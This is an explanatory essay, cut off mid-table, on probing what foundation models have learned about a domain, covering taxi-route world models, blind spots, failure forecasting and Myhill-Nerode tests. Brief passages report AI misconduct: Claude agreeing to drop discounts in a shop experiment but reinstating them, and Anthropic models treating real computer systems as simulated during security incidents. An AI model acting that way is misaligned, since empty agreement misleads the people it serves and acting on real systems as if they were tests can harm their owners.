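# Probing the World Models of Foundation Models to Find Their Limits Before Trying to Fix Them

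## What foundation models, world models and blind spots are

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained AI models on turn-by-turn directions built from New York taxi rides. The models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and one of them found the true shortest route for 97% of trips it had not seen. But the street map implied by the models' routes could not exist, because it had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. The routes also became unreliable when the researchers forced the models to take detours.

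Similarly, many AI systems seem to do a hard task well even though what they have learned about its domain is partly wrong. Test scores and human intuition don't reliably reveal these errors. Researchers look for them by probing what a model has learned about its domain, preferably before anyone tries to fix the model.

The systems discussed here are mostly foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) coined the term for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a familiar example.

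In most of the training, the model predicts what comes next. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feed the model a sequence $s$, and have it output a probability $m(a \mid s)$ for every token $a$ that might follow. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually followed a higher probability, and repeat this many times. Nobody has to write out the correct answers, because the text already contains them. Tokens can also stand for things other than words, such as compass directions in the taxi study, and moves in a board game or the positions of planets in other experiments.

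After its initial training, a foundation model can be adapted with a small set of examples. A developer may train it a little further on them, which is called fine-tuning, or a user may put them in the prompt. For this reason, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats a foundation model as a kind of learner that takes a small dataset and returns a rule for getting from inputs to outputs. Many rules will fit a small dataset, and which one the model returns depends on what it learned earlier, including anything it learned about how the domain works.

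Researchers describe how a domain works in terms of its state, which is everything about the present situation that determines what can happen next. In chess, this is roughly the position on the board. Keyon Vafa, the lead author of both studies, offers a simpler case in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). A frog hops along a row of lily pads, calling out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move. On the last pad, it can only stay or turn back. A listener hears the calls but never sees the pond. Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts at the left end. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the frog on the second pad, so the same calls can follow either history. A listener who has worked out the layout of the pond therefore needs to remember only which pad the frog is on.

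Vafa and colleagues describe a world model as a set of possible states plus a mapping $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ (here, a history of calls) to a state $\phi(x)$. A foundation model's world model is whatever it has implicitly learned about a domain's states and how they change. The true world model is the domain's real rules. For the taxi models, this was the Manhattan street network, which differed greatly from what they had learned.

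### Two meanings of "world model"

The phrase "world model" has another common meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", and World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) ranks it among the most overloaded terms in AI. In robotics and video research, a world model is a system deliberately trained to predict what follows an action. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li explains in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) that a language model predicts the next word, while a world model predicts what happens if you move an object or open a door. It estimates $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state given the current state and an action. "Learned simulator" is a clearer name for such a system.

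Both meanings of "world model" share an origin. World Labs traces the phrase to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) starts the machine-learning history with a 2018 proposal by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber for a simulator in which an agent could plan. Dreamer, a later system, learned how to act entirely inside its own predictions, and Google's Genie models generate video worlds that a user can move through.

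A learned simulator differs from an ordinary language model in its training target, though both can use the same kind of network. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) says that language models learn about the world "without an explicit notion of action in the objective". *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model whose objective does include actions. It was trained to predict what a terminal, a search engine or other software will return after an agent acts, so it is a learned simulator whose world consists of text.

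A learned simulator can also misrepresent its domain. The political scientist Amy Zegart gives an example in the Stanford HAI interview. Suppose a simulated city makes wet roads less slippery than real ones, and engineers use it to both train and test a self-driving car. The car learns to drive too fast in the rain and still scores well, because the test contains the same mistake.

The two meanings of "world model" confuse public arguments. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, considers large language models a dead end and is building "world models" at a startup called AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). These are learned simulators. Whether language models have learned anything about the world is a separate question that needs separate evidence, but people could easily mistake LeCun's position for a finding that they haven't.

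### Failures, known and unknown

A failure case is a single input that a model gets wrong, while a failure mode is a recurring pattern of errors with a common cause. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the example of a neural network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. If such a network labels a harmless lesion malignant, that photograph is a failure case. The researchers found that the network was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in their collection. This tendency is a failure mode, and correcting the label on one photograph would not remove it.

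A blind spot is a set of inputs on which a model fails systematically without its builders or users knowing. Photographs with rulers were a blind spot until the researchers noticed the pattern, and then they became a known weakness, even though the network had not changed.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction based on the model's confidence. A "known unknown" is an input that the model gets wrong with low confidence, and an "unknown unknown" is one that it gets wrong with high confidence. For example, suppose an image classifier is trained on photographs of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Color alone separates the two animals, so the classifier may learn color and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. A common way to find a model's weak areas is to look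 where the model is unsure, which would miss the white dog.

Chatbots state false things with great confidence, and most users now know this in general. But users mostly don't know which topics are affected, so many blind spots can remain.

Photographs of cats and dogs are a narrow domain. In an open-ended domain, nobody can list all the possible tasks in advance, and no complete rulebook exists. Running a small shop is an example, and Anthropic once had its model Claude try it. As Gary Marcus recounts in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, an employee questioned offering Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claude agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A tester could have written a very long list of shopkeeping problems without including this one.

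### The dispute over language models

Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language researchers split almost evenly on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

One camp holds that prediction at a large enough scale produces real models of the world. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a 2023 interview that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*). The online essay *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* illustrates the reasoning with a transcript in which a physics student questions a professor, who thinks in silence and then answers. To predict the answer accurately, a model has to predict the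 silent thinking, so it has to work out what the professor knows about physics and how the professor will apply it. On this view, "next-token predictor" describes the training task but doesn't specify what training has built inside the model.

Some experiments support this. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies that found the state of a game board, and the geographical coordinates of places, represented inside models that learned only from sequences. It also lists failures at keeping track of states and at multi-step causal reasoning. But the argument about the professor only shows what near-perfect prediction of everything would require. Real models predict imperfectly, and a model can predict well by using shortcuts, as the lesion network did with rulers.

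Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known voice on the other side, argues that language models lack world models, which he defines as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. Ordinary software is designed to have them. A chess program, for example, stores which piece is on which square and updates the record after every move. Nobody can point to a comparable record in a language model. According to Marcus, this is why a model handles chess openings well, since they appear many times in its training data, but gets lost in the middle of the game, where it runs out of memorized games. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but made that move in an actual game. It also described the actor Harry Shearer as British, although it is clear from Wikipedia and thousands of other pages that he is American. Marcus accepts one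 solid counterexample, a model that appears to keep track of the board in the game Othello.

Studies of the brain show that language is distinct from other abilities, including world modeling. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum (2026), writing in *Daedalus*, takes this as a sign that language alone will not be enough to build a thinking machine.

Marcus's examples come from models of mid-2025, and newer ones are much better. But leading models still sometimes make illegal chess moves, according to *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a July blog post about the benchmark ChessBench. Marcus's view has also shifted a little. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, from April 2026, calls the coding tool Claude Code "genuinely impressive" but still not to be trusted, and favors systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. An occasional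 illegal move is good evidence that a model's picture of the board is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the model has no picture. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point against an earlier version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, writing that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well.

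### Which parts are right, and for what

Some of this dispute is about what "world model" means, so people can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it has one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about. Their own criterion is modest. Roughly, a network has a world model if a simple function can read some aspect of the world off its internal activity, and that aspect wasn't already just as easy to read off the input. They apply this to a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, which counts as a small model of the reviewer's state of mind. It presumably wouldn't meet Marcus's standard, which requires lasting records of entities.

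The disagreement can also go the other way. A program could play tic-tac-toe from a giant table listing every possible sequence of moves and the resulting board. It would predict perfectly and pass a test that looked only at its outputs, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

Andreas (2025), in *Language Models as World Models?*, accepts that the question is partly terminological but holds that its most important parts are empirical. Mitchell describes a scale, also by Andreas, that makes the empirical parts easier to investigate. It ranks models by the questions they can help answer. For the solar system, a look-up table answers only the questions whose answers are stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions but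 not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. That requires a simulation of gravity. Knowing which questions each one answers correctly is more useful than deciding which "really" is a model of the solar system.

A flaw in a world model may do no harm in the task people use the model for today but a lot of harm in the next one. The taxi models, for example, worked well as long as every road was open. Vafa and colleagues build their 2025 study around a similar example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted the paths of the planets with great precision. Isaac Newton's laws predicted the same paths, so tests on orbits alone would have given little reason to prefer either theory. But Newton's laws also apply to cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's don't cover.

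There is also a theoretical reason to expect mixed answers. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent able to achieve a broad class of goals given in language must have a predictive model of part of its world, the situations and actions that bear on those goals. The theorem doesn't require a predictive model of the rest, so a capable system could be reliable across everything its users normally ask for and badly wrong just outside it.

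### Two routes to a model's limits

When researchers know a domain's rules, they can start by comparing the model's picture of the domain with the true world model, then work out which tasks any discrepancy should impair. For example, a model whose map contains false streets should do badly when forced off its usual routes, and the taxi models did. This method needs explicit and complete rules. Vafa and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their taxi study, whose measures apply only where the world has a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

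Nobody can write down such rules for medical advice or for running a shop. In these areas, researchers collect failures, by hand or with automated searches, and try to infer what the model has wrong. This can work only if the failures follow some pattern. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by biased training data clump together, as the white dogs do, and that the available data describe the examples well enough to tell one clump from another. They point out that no method will beat blind search if the second assumption fails. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) reviews work that provides some evidence for the first assumption. In that work, people searched for a model's confident errors in a game-like setting, and the errors they found followed patterns.

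Several explanations usually fit the same failures, which makes it hard to work backwards to the cause. A classifier may label white dogs as cats because of their color, or because the photographs of white dogs happened to be taken indoors, where most of the cats were. More photographs of white dogs on sofas won't distinguish these explanations. A photograph of a black cat on a sofa might, because the classifier should label it a dog if it relies on color and a cat if it relies on the room.

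## Deciding whether to look for limits before attempting repairs

When a model fails, its developers usually have a repair to hand, such as more training examples, a longer prompt or a filter on the output. Looking for the cause first costs time and money. The case for doing it anyway rests on four premises:

- Neither test scores nor human intuition can forecast where a model will fail.
- Many failures come from a wrong picture of the domain.
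- Finding the flaw in that picture explains many failures at once.
- A repair made without a diagnosis may move the failure or hide it.

The claim about forecasting has the best evidence. The claim that many failures come from an inaccurate world model is only partly established, and the benefit of explaining many failures at once depends on that claim.

### Can people tell where a model will fail?

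People usually decide what to use a language model for by trying it on a few questions and guessing how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guesswork the human generalization function. They show that it can cause a more capable model to perform worse in practice than a less capable one.

Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly, but one can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user of the weaker model soon notices its limits and sticks to arithmetic, while a user of the stronger one may conclude that it can do any mathematics. If that second user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the stronger model does at least as well as the weaker one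 on every question.

A benchmark misses this because it averages over a fixed set of questions. The performance that a user actually gets from a model $f$ is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $t$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the user's questions that are $x$. Since $h$ depends on the model, a new model can change which questions people ask as well as how many it gets right.

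To measure how people generalize, the researchers ran an online survey using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then could revise their estimate. They didn't revise it for most random pairs of questions, so in later rounds the researchers favored pairs that were more likely to prompt a revision. They collected 18,972 responses and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after people saw a wrong answer and a 32% chance after they saw a right one.

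The researchers then compared the confidence BERT predicted people would have with the real answers of eight models. For each question, the score was

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the person's confidence that the answer will be correct, and $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. A person with a given $\alpha$ relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For people who need 50% confidence, GPT-4 did best, with a normalized score of 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca did worst, with 0.466. For people who need 99% confidence, the order reversed. Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379.

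The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored within 0.013 of each other on a sample of 500 question pairs, and BERT's predictions of people's responses stood in for real ones. But GPT-4's large lead did disappear once mistakes were penalized heavily. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong, and they were about as overconfident with GPT-4 as with a far weaker model.

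A more cautious user might trust a model with easy questions and check its answers to hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this would work for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named large cities near a given place, answered science questions, and edited or reformatted information. A survey of people's expectations gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of people who would fail it. The researchers worded the questions in 15 ways and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which included refusals and replies that didn't answer the question.

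Intuition had some value here, because the models got fewer answers right as the difficulty rose. But the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which the models were safe. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. Science was the exception, since GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty. Checking didn't solve the problem either, because people who judged the models' answers in a second study often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and a range of anagrams were the only questions on which the models made few mistakes and people missed few of them.

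Both studies are now dated. The newest GPT model in either is GPT-4, from 2023, and the study of difficulty left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of 2024, but these anecdotes don't show how common the mistakes were.

Newer models are far more capable, but their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how well the company's coding agents do tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that serves models. The length of a task seemed to matter less. In October, agents finished 46%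 of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

Uneven performance can still be predictable. Few outsiders would have guessed these two rates, but now that OpenAI has measured them, researchers can use them to forecast how the agents will do at each kind of work. Researchers still can't use them to predict which quarter of the serving tasks will succeed. The rates also don't show that OpenAI's researchers judge their agents badly, because it can make sense to hand over a task with a one-in-four chance of success if little is lost when the attempt fails.

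### Can anything forecast a failure?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, advise economists who want to use these models to process text. They conclude that the models make errors and that "these errors cannot be reliably predicted". They reason that a model's test scores can't be read like a person's, though it's natural to read them that way. Someone who does very well in a chemistry exam can probably handle other chemistry problems, but a model may fail at problems very similar to ones it can solve. In one study they cite, a model that could reliably compute $(9/5)x + 32$ could not compute $(7/5)x + 31$. In another, models could program with lists whose items are numbered from 0, but not from 1.

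These examples also suggest that someone might predict errors by rating how unusual each task is. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears all over the internet, and most programming languages count from 0. In both cases, the models failed on the rarer version of the task.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a forecasting method along these lines in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for a question's demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. The tested model's ability on each scale is the level at which it answers about half the questions correctly. Suppose there are only four scales, and a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has demands of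 (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question's demand is 4.

The researchers tried this on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For each model, they trained a program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the question's ratings, including an added rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured the program's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Perfect forecasts score 1 and random ones score 0.5. Using the model's average benchmark score as the forecast also scores 0.5, because every question gets the same estimate.

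The program scored 0.84 on questions from tasks it had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. So Ludwig and colleagues' conclusion is too strong if it means that no method can forecast errors, but it holds up fairly well for forecasts based on test scores and intuition.

These forecasts have limits. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the program ranks about one pair in four wrongly. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for models that reason at length before answering, as leading models now do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in their collection of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, so more data might fix it. Their collection also had few tasks that require a model to act over many steps, as OpenAI's agents do.

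More importantly, the method needs the tested model's results on a large set of rated questions, so using it already involves looking for limits before attempting repairs. It may come to need fewer questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues got nearly the same ability profiles from a smaller collection, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks for testing.

### Do failures come from a wrong picture of the domain?

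A low ability rating doesn't show whether a model has anything in particular wrong, or what that is. Ludwig and colleagues call the evidence "at best mixed" for the possibility that models have learned accurate world models and their odd mistakes are just noise. They cite the taxi model with its impossible map of Manhattan, and another model that predicted the orbits of planets accurately without having learned the law of gravity.

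Both models clearly have a wrong picture of their domain, but they were trained for the experiments, on one kind of sequence, in domains whose rules the researchers already knew. A leading chatbot has learned from a huge variety of text, and its mistakes can have other causes.

Some failures are just accumulated slips. If a model gets 98% of simple additions right and its slips are independent, it will get a question with ten such additions right only about 82% of the time ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$), which makes it look much worse at arithmetic than it is. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that benchmark designers often make questions harder in this way. Other failures depend on wording. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe a model failing when a user types "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeding with "3913 + 92 =". The sum is the same, so it's hard to blame the failure on a wrong picture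 of addition.

Leading models sometimes badly misjudge their situation. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several security incidents, its models mistook real computer systems for simulated ones during tests, partly because the testers had told them they were in a simulation.

None of this work measures what share of a leading model's failures come from a wrong world model. It is reasonable to guess that many do, since researchers often find a wrong world model when they can check, but they have mostly checked in domains with simple, known rules. In other domains, a wrong world model is one hypothesis to test against more ordinary ones, such as slips and sensitivity to wording.

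### What a diagnosis adds

If a model's picture of a domain has a flaw, finding it should explain many failures. One false street in a map can spoil every route that uses it, and a developer who knows about the street can list those routes without trying them all. But a model may have no single flaw to find. According to Ludwig and colleagues, the model of planetary orbits relied on separate rules of thumb for particular tasks. If a model's knowledge of a domain consists of hundreds of such rules, each diagnosis may explain only a few failures.

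Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues offer some indirect support for the more hopeful view. They found that six of their ratings of a question's properties predicted failures about as well as the full set. However, a property such as being unusual only describes where failures happen, and failures on unusual questions could still have many different causes.

Repairing a model without a diagnosis can go wrong. Ludwig and colleagues asked whether GPT-4o could predict the fate of bills in the US Congress from their descriptions, or had already seen the bills in training. They gave it the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions, and it completed 344 of them word for word. Telling the model to ignore everything after the date of the bill, an obvious repair, had little effect on this memorization. GPT-4o still completed 330 descriptions, and in a similar test with financial headlines, exact completions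 rose from 60 to 73.

A repair can also replace one failure with another. Early models often avoided questions, and developers trained later ones to be more helpful. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the later models gave more correct answers, but also many more wrong answers in place of avoidant ones. This is arguably worse for a user who can't tell which answers are wrong.

But some repairs work without any diagnosis. Suppose an economist wants to know what share of 10,000 bills concern health, and a model labels 30% of them that way. The economist reads a random 500 and finds that the model's figure for those is 4 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 26%, and the economist doesn't need to know why the model overcounts. In general, if $\hat V_r$ is the model's label for text $r$ and $V_r$ is the label that a careful reader would give, the corrected average is

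$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \hat V_r \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r \in S} \left(V_r - \hat V_r\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $S$ is the random sample of $n$ texts that someone has read. Ludwig and colleagues recommend a version of this correction for estimating economic relationships, and show that it can give more precise results than the human-read sample alone.

The correction still requires someone to measure the errors first, and it fixes only the average. The economist doesn't know which of the other 9,500 bills have wrong labels, and would have to draw a new sample for bills from another period or country. A diagnosis is more useful when individual answers matter, as in medicine, or when a model must work in conditions nobody has sampled.

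### Will the next model remove the limit anyway?

Even a correct diagnosis may be a waste of effort if the next model doesn't have the problem. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is an example. It puts a player into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

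Other measures show fast progress too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 23% to 46% in seven months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of that gain.

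Anyone who planned a long project in March to repair a model's weakness at ARC-AGI-3 would probably have done better to wait. This is a good reason not to put much effort into repairing a well-known weakness that developers are already working on.

The expectation that newer models will fix a weakness anyway is a much worse reason not to look for unknown weaknesses than not to repair known ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a public benchmark, so every developer could see from its low scores where models fell short. Nobody is working on a weakness that nobody knows about. General improvements might happen to fix it, but the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did little to improve performance on the easy questions in Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' tests.

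The perfect score also depended on the setup. It came from a run with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. OpenAI had earlier raised the score of another model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings so that it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed what had happened so far. Some of that model's apparent inability to learn new games may therefore have been a problem with what it could remember between moves. This is a reason to diagnose before repairing, since changing a setting takes far less work than training a model on thousands of games. A score of 100% on one benchmark with the best setup also doesn't show how well the model will do on unfamiliar tasks with a user's own software.

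Progress also makes the remaining failures harder to find. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. People will trust better models with more important work, so a rare failure may do more damage than a common one did before.

The rapid replacement of models is therefore a stronger argument against repairs than against tests. A developer who retrains a model to remove a weakness may have to start again with the next model, but can run the old tests on it in an afternoon. Those tests will gradually become too easy and won't find new kinds of failure, but they will show whether the old limit is gone.

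### When to look first

Looking first makes sense when it should prevent more harm than it costs. As a rough rule, this is when

$$d \cdot N \cdot p \cdot L > C$$

Here $N$ is the number of times people will use the model before replacing it, $p$ is the share of uses that run into an undiscovered failure, $L$ is the average cost of such a failure, $d$ is the fraction of that cost that looking first would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of looking.

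Suppose a company uses a model to draft 10,000 routine emails. If 1% of the drafts contain a mistake, each mistake costs $2 of someone's time to fix, and testing would prevent half of them, testing saves $100. The company should use the model and repair problems as they come up. Now suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest 10,000 drug doses. If 0.1% are dangerously wrong, each of those does $200,000 of harm, and testing would prevent half of the harm, testing saves $1 million. The hospital should look for the model's limits first, even if testing costs several hundred thousand dollars.

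Reversibility matters because it changes $L$. A mistake in a draft email does little harm because someone reads the draft before sending it. If the model sends the emails itself, or can delete files or move money, a mistake may be impossible to undo. If the model will soon be replaced, $N$ is smaller, which weakens the case for a study that applies only to that model. But if the tests will work on later models, $N$ should also include the uses of those models.

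The hard part is estimating $p$, because nobody knows how often a model fails until they test it. A sensible first step is to check a small random sample of the real work. If 300 cases contain no failures, the true rate is probably below 1%. For the emails, that is enough to decide. For the drug doses, a rate below 1% could still mean up to 100 dangerous errors, so the hospital would need either a far larger sample or a way to search where failures are most likely.

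## Comparing a model's outputs with rules that are fully known

In a domain with fully known rules, such as a board game or a street network, a program can easily check a large sample of a model's moves. Deciding what to check is harder. The taxi models made legal turns almost every time even though their maps were impossible, so checking only whether turns were legal would have missed the flaw.

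### Rules as an automaton

Vafa and colleagues designed the tests in their taxi study for domains whose rules form a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and input symbol. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small example that tracks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 1 switches it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. The string 10110 has three 1s, so the automaton finishes in "odd".

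The frog on its five lily pads is also an automaton. Its symbols are the calls "right", "left" and "stay". Its states are the five pads and a "reject" state, which it enters on any call that would take the frog off the end of the row. No call leads out of "reject", so one illegal call makes the whole sequence invalid.

The obvious way to test a model against an automaton is to give the model valid histories and count how often its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model gives positive probability to exactly the legal next moves after every valid history, it can generate exactly the sequences that the rules allow. A perfect match would therefore be conclusive, but a nearly perfect score may be very weak evidence that the model has learned the rules.

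They show this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is just the number of disks in each column. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes only legal moves as long as no column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of boards with no full column is $(1000/1001)^7 \approx 99.3\%$. The predictor looks almost perfect, although it has no information about the board.

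The test fails because different states can allow the same long sequences of moves. In one pair of boards from the study, the shortest sequence that is legal on one board but not the other has four moves. But about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards, so they can't be used to distinguish them.

### Compression and distinction

A better test comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. Myhill and Nerode showed that a finite automaton can capture a set of rules if and only if the histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state per group.

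Histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and histories that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, which may be long. A model fails at compression if it treats two histories differently when they lead to the same state, and at distinction if it misses the differences between histories that lead to different states.

To measure this, Vafa and colleagues divide up the continuations of two states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The Myhill-Nerode interior contains every continuation that is valid from both. The Myhill-Nerode boundary, $B_{\text{true}}$, contains the continuations that are valid from $q_1$ and become invalid from $q_2$ only at their last step.

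The model has a boundary too. A trained network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the researchers need a threshold $\epsilon$, which they set at 1%. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each token in it a probability above $\epsilon$. Take two histories, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $D_{\text{model}}$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and $D_{\text{true}}$ the set of those that are really valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The model's boundary, $B_{\text{model}}$, contains the members of $D_{\text{model}}$ that the model rejects after $s_2$ only at their last step. Then

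$$\text{boundary recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{true}} \cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|}$$

$$\text{boundary precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}} \cap D_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}$$

where the vertical bars count a set's members, and $\cap$ picks out the members that two sets share. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

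In the frog example, the next call alone can't separate pad 3 from pad 2, because all three calls are legal on both. "Left, left" can separate them, because it takes the frog from pad 3 to pad 1 but off the row from pad 2. "Left, stay, left" and "stay, left, left" do the same. Among continuations of up to three calls, these three make up the whole boundary between the two pads.

Suppose a model loses count whenever the frog stays. After "right, right", which leads to pad 3, it accepts "left, left". After "right, right, left", which leads to pad 2, it correctly rejects "left, left". But it accepts the two continuations containing "stay" after both histories, so it detects only one of the three real differences and its recall is 1/3. Suppose it also wrongly rejects "right, right" from pad 2. Its own boundary then contains "left, left" and "right, right", but only "left, left" is a real difference,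 so its precision is 1/2. The Connect-4 predictor accepts everything after every history, so its recall is 0 for any two different boards.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay". The true boundary between them is empty, so any difference the model finds is a mistake. A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise. Long routes have too many continuations to check them all, so the researchers sampled 30 after one history and scored the pair 0 if the model rejected any of them after the other. Sampling can make the score too high but not too low, since more samples might reveal more disagreements.

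### The Manhattan study

The Manhattan street network in the study has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state is a current intersection plus a destination, which makes about 21 million states. Each training route began with its origin and destination, followed by compass directions. The taxi records gave only the ends of each trip, so Vafa and colleagues had to generate the routes, and they did it in three ways:

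- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between two points.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes, each the shortest after the researchers added random delays to imitate traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes between random points, with a random legal turn at every intersection.

They trained a separate model on each kind of route and compared the new measures with two older tests. One was the share of next turns that were legal. The other used an activation probe, a small predictor that estimates the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity.

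| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
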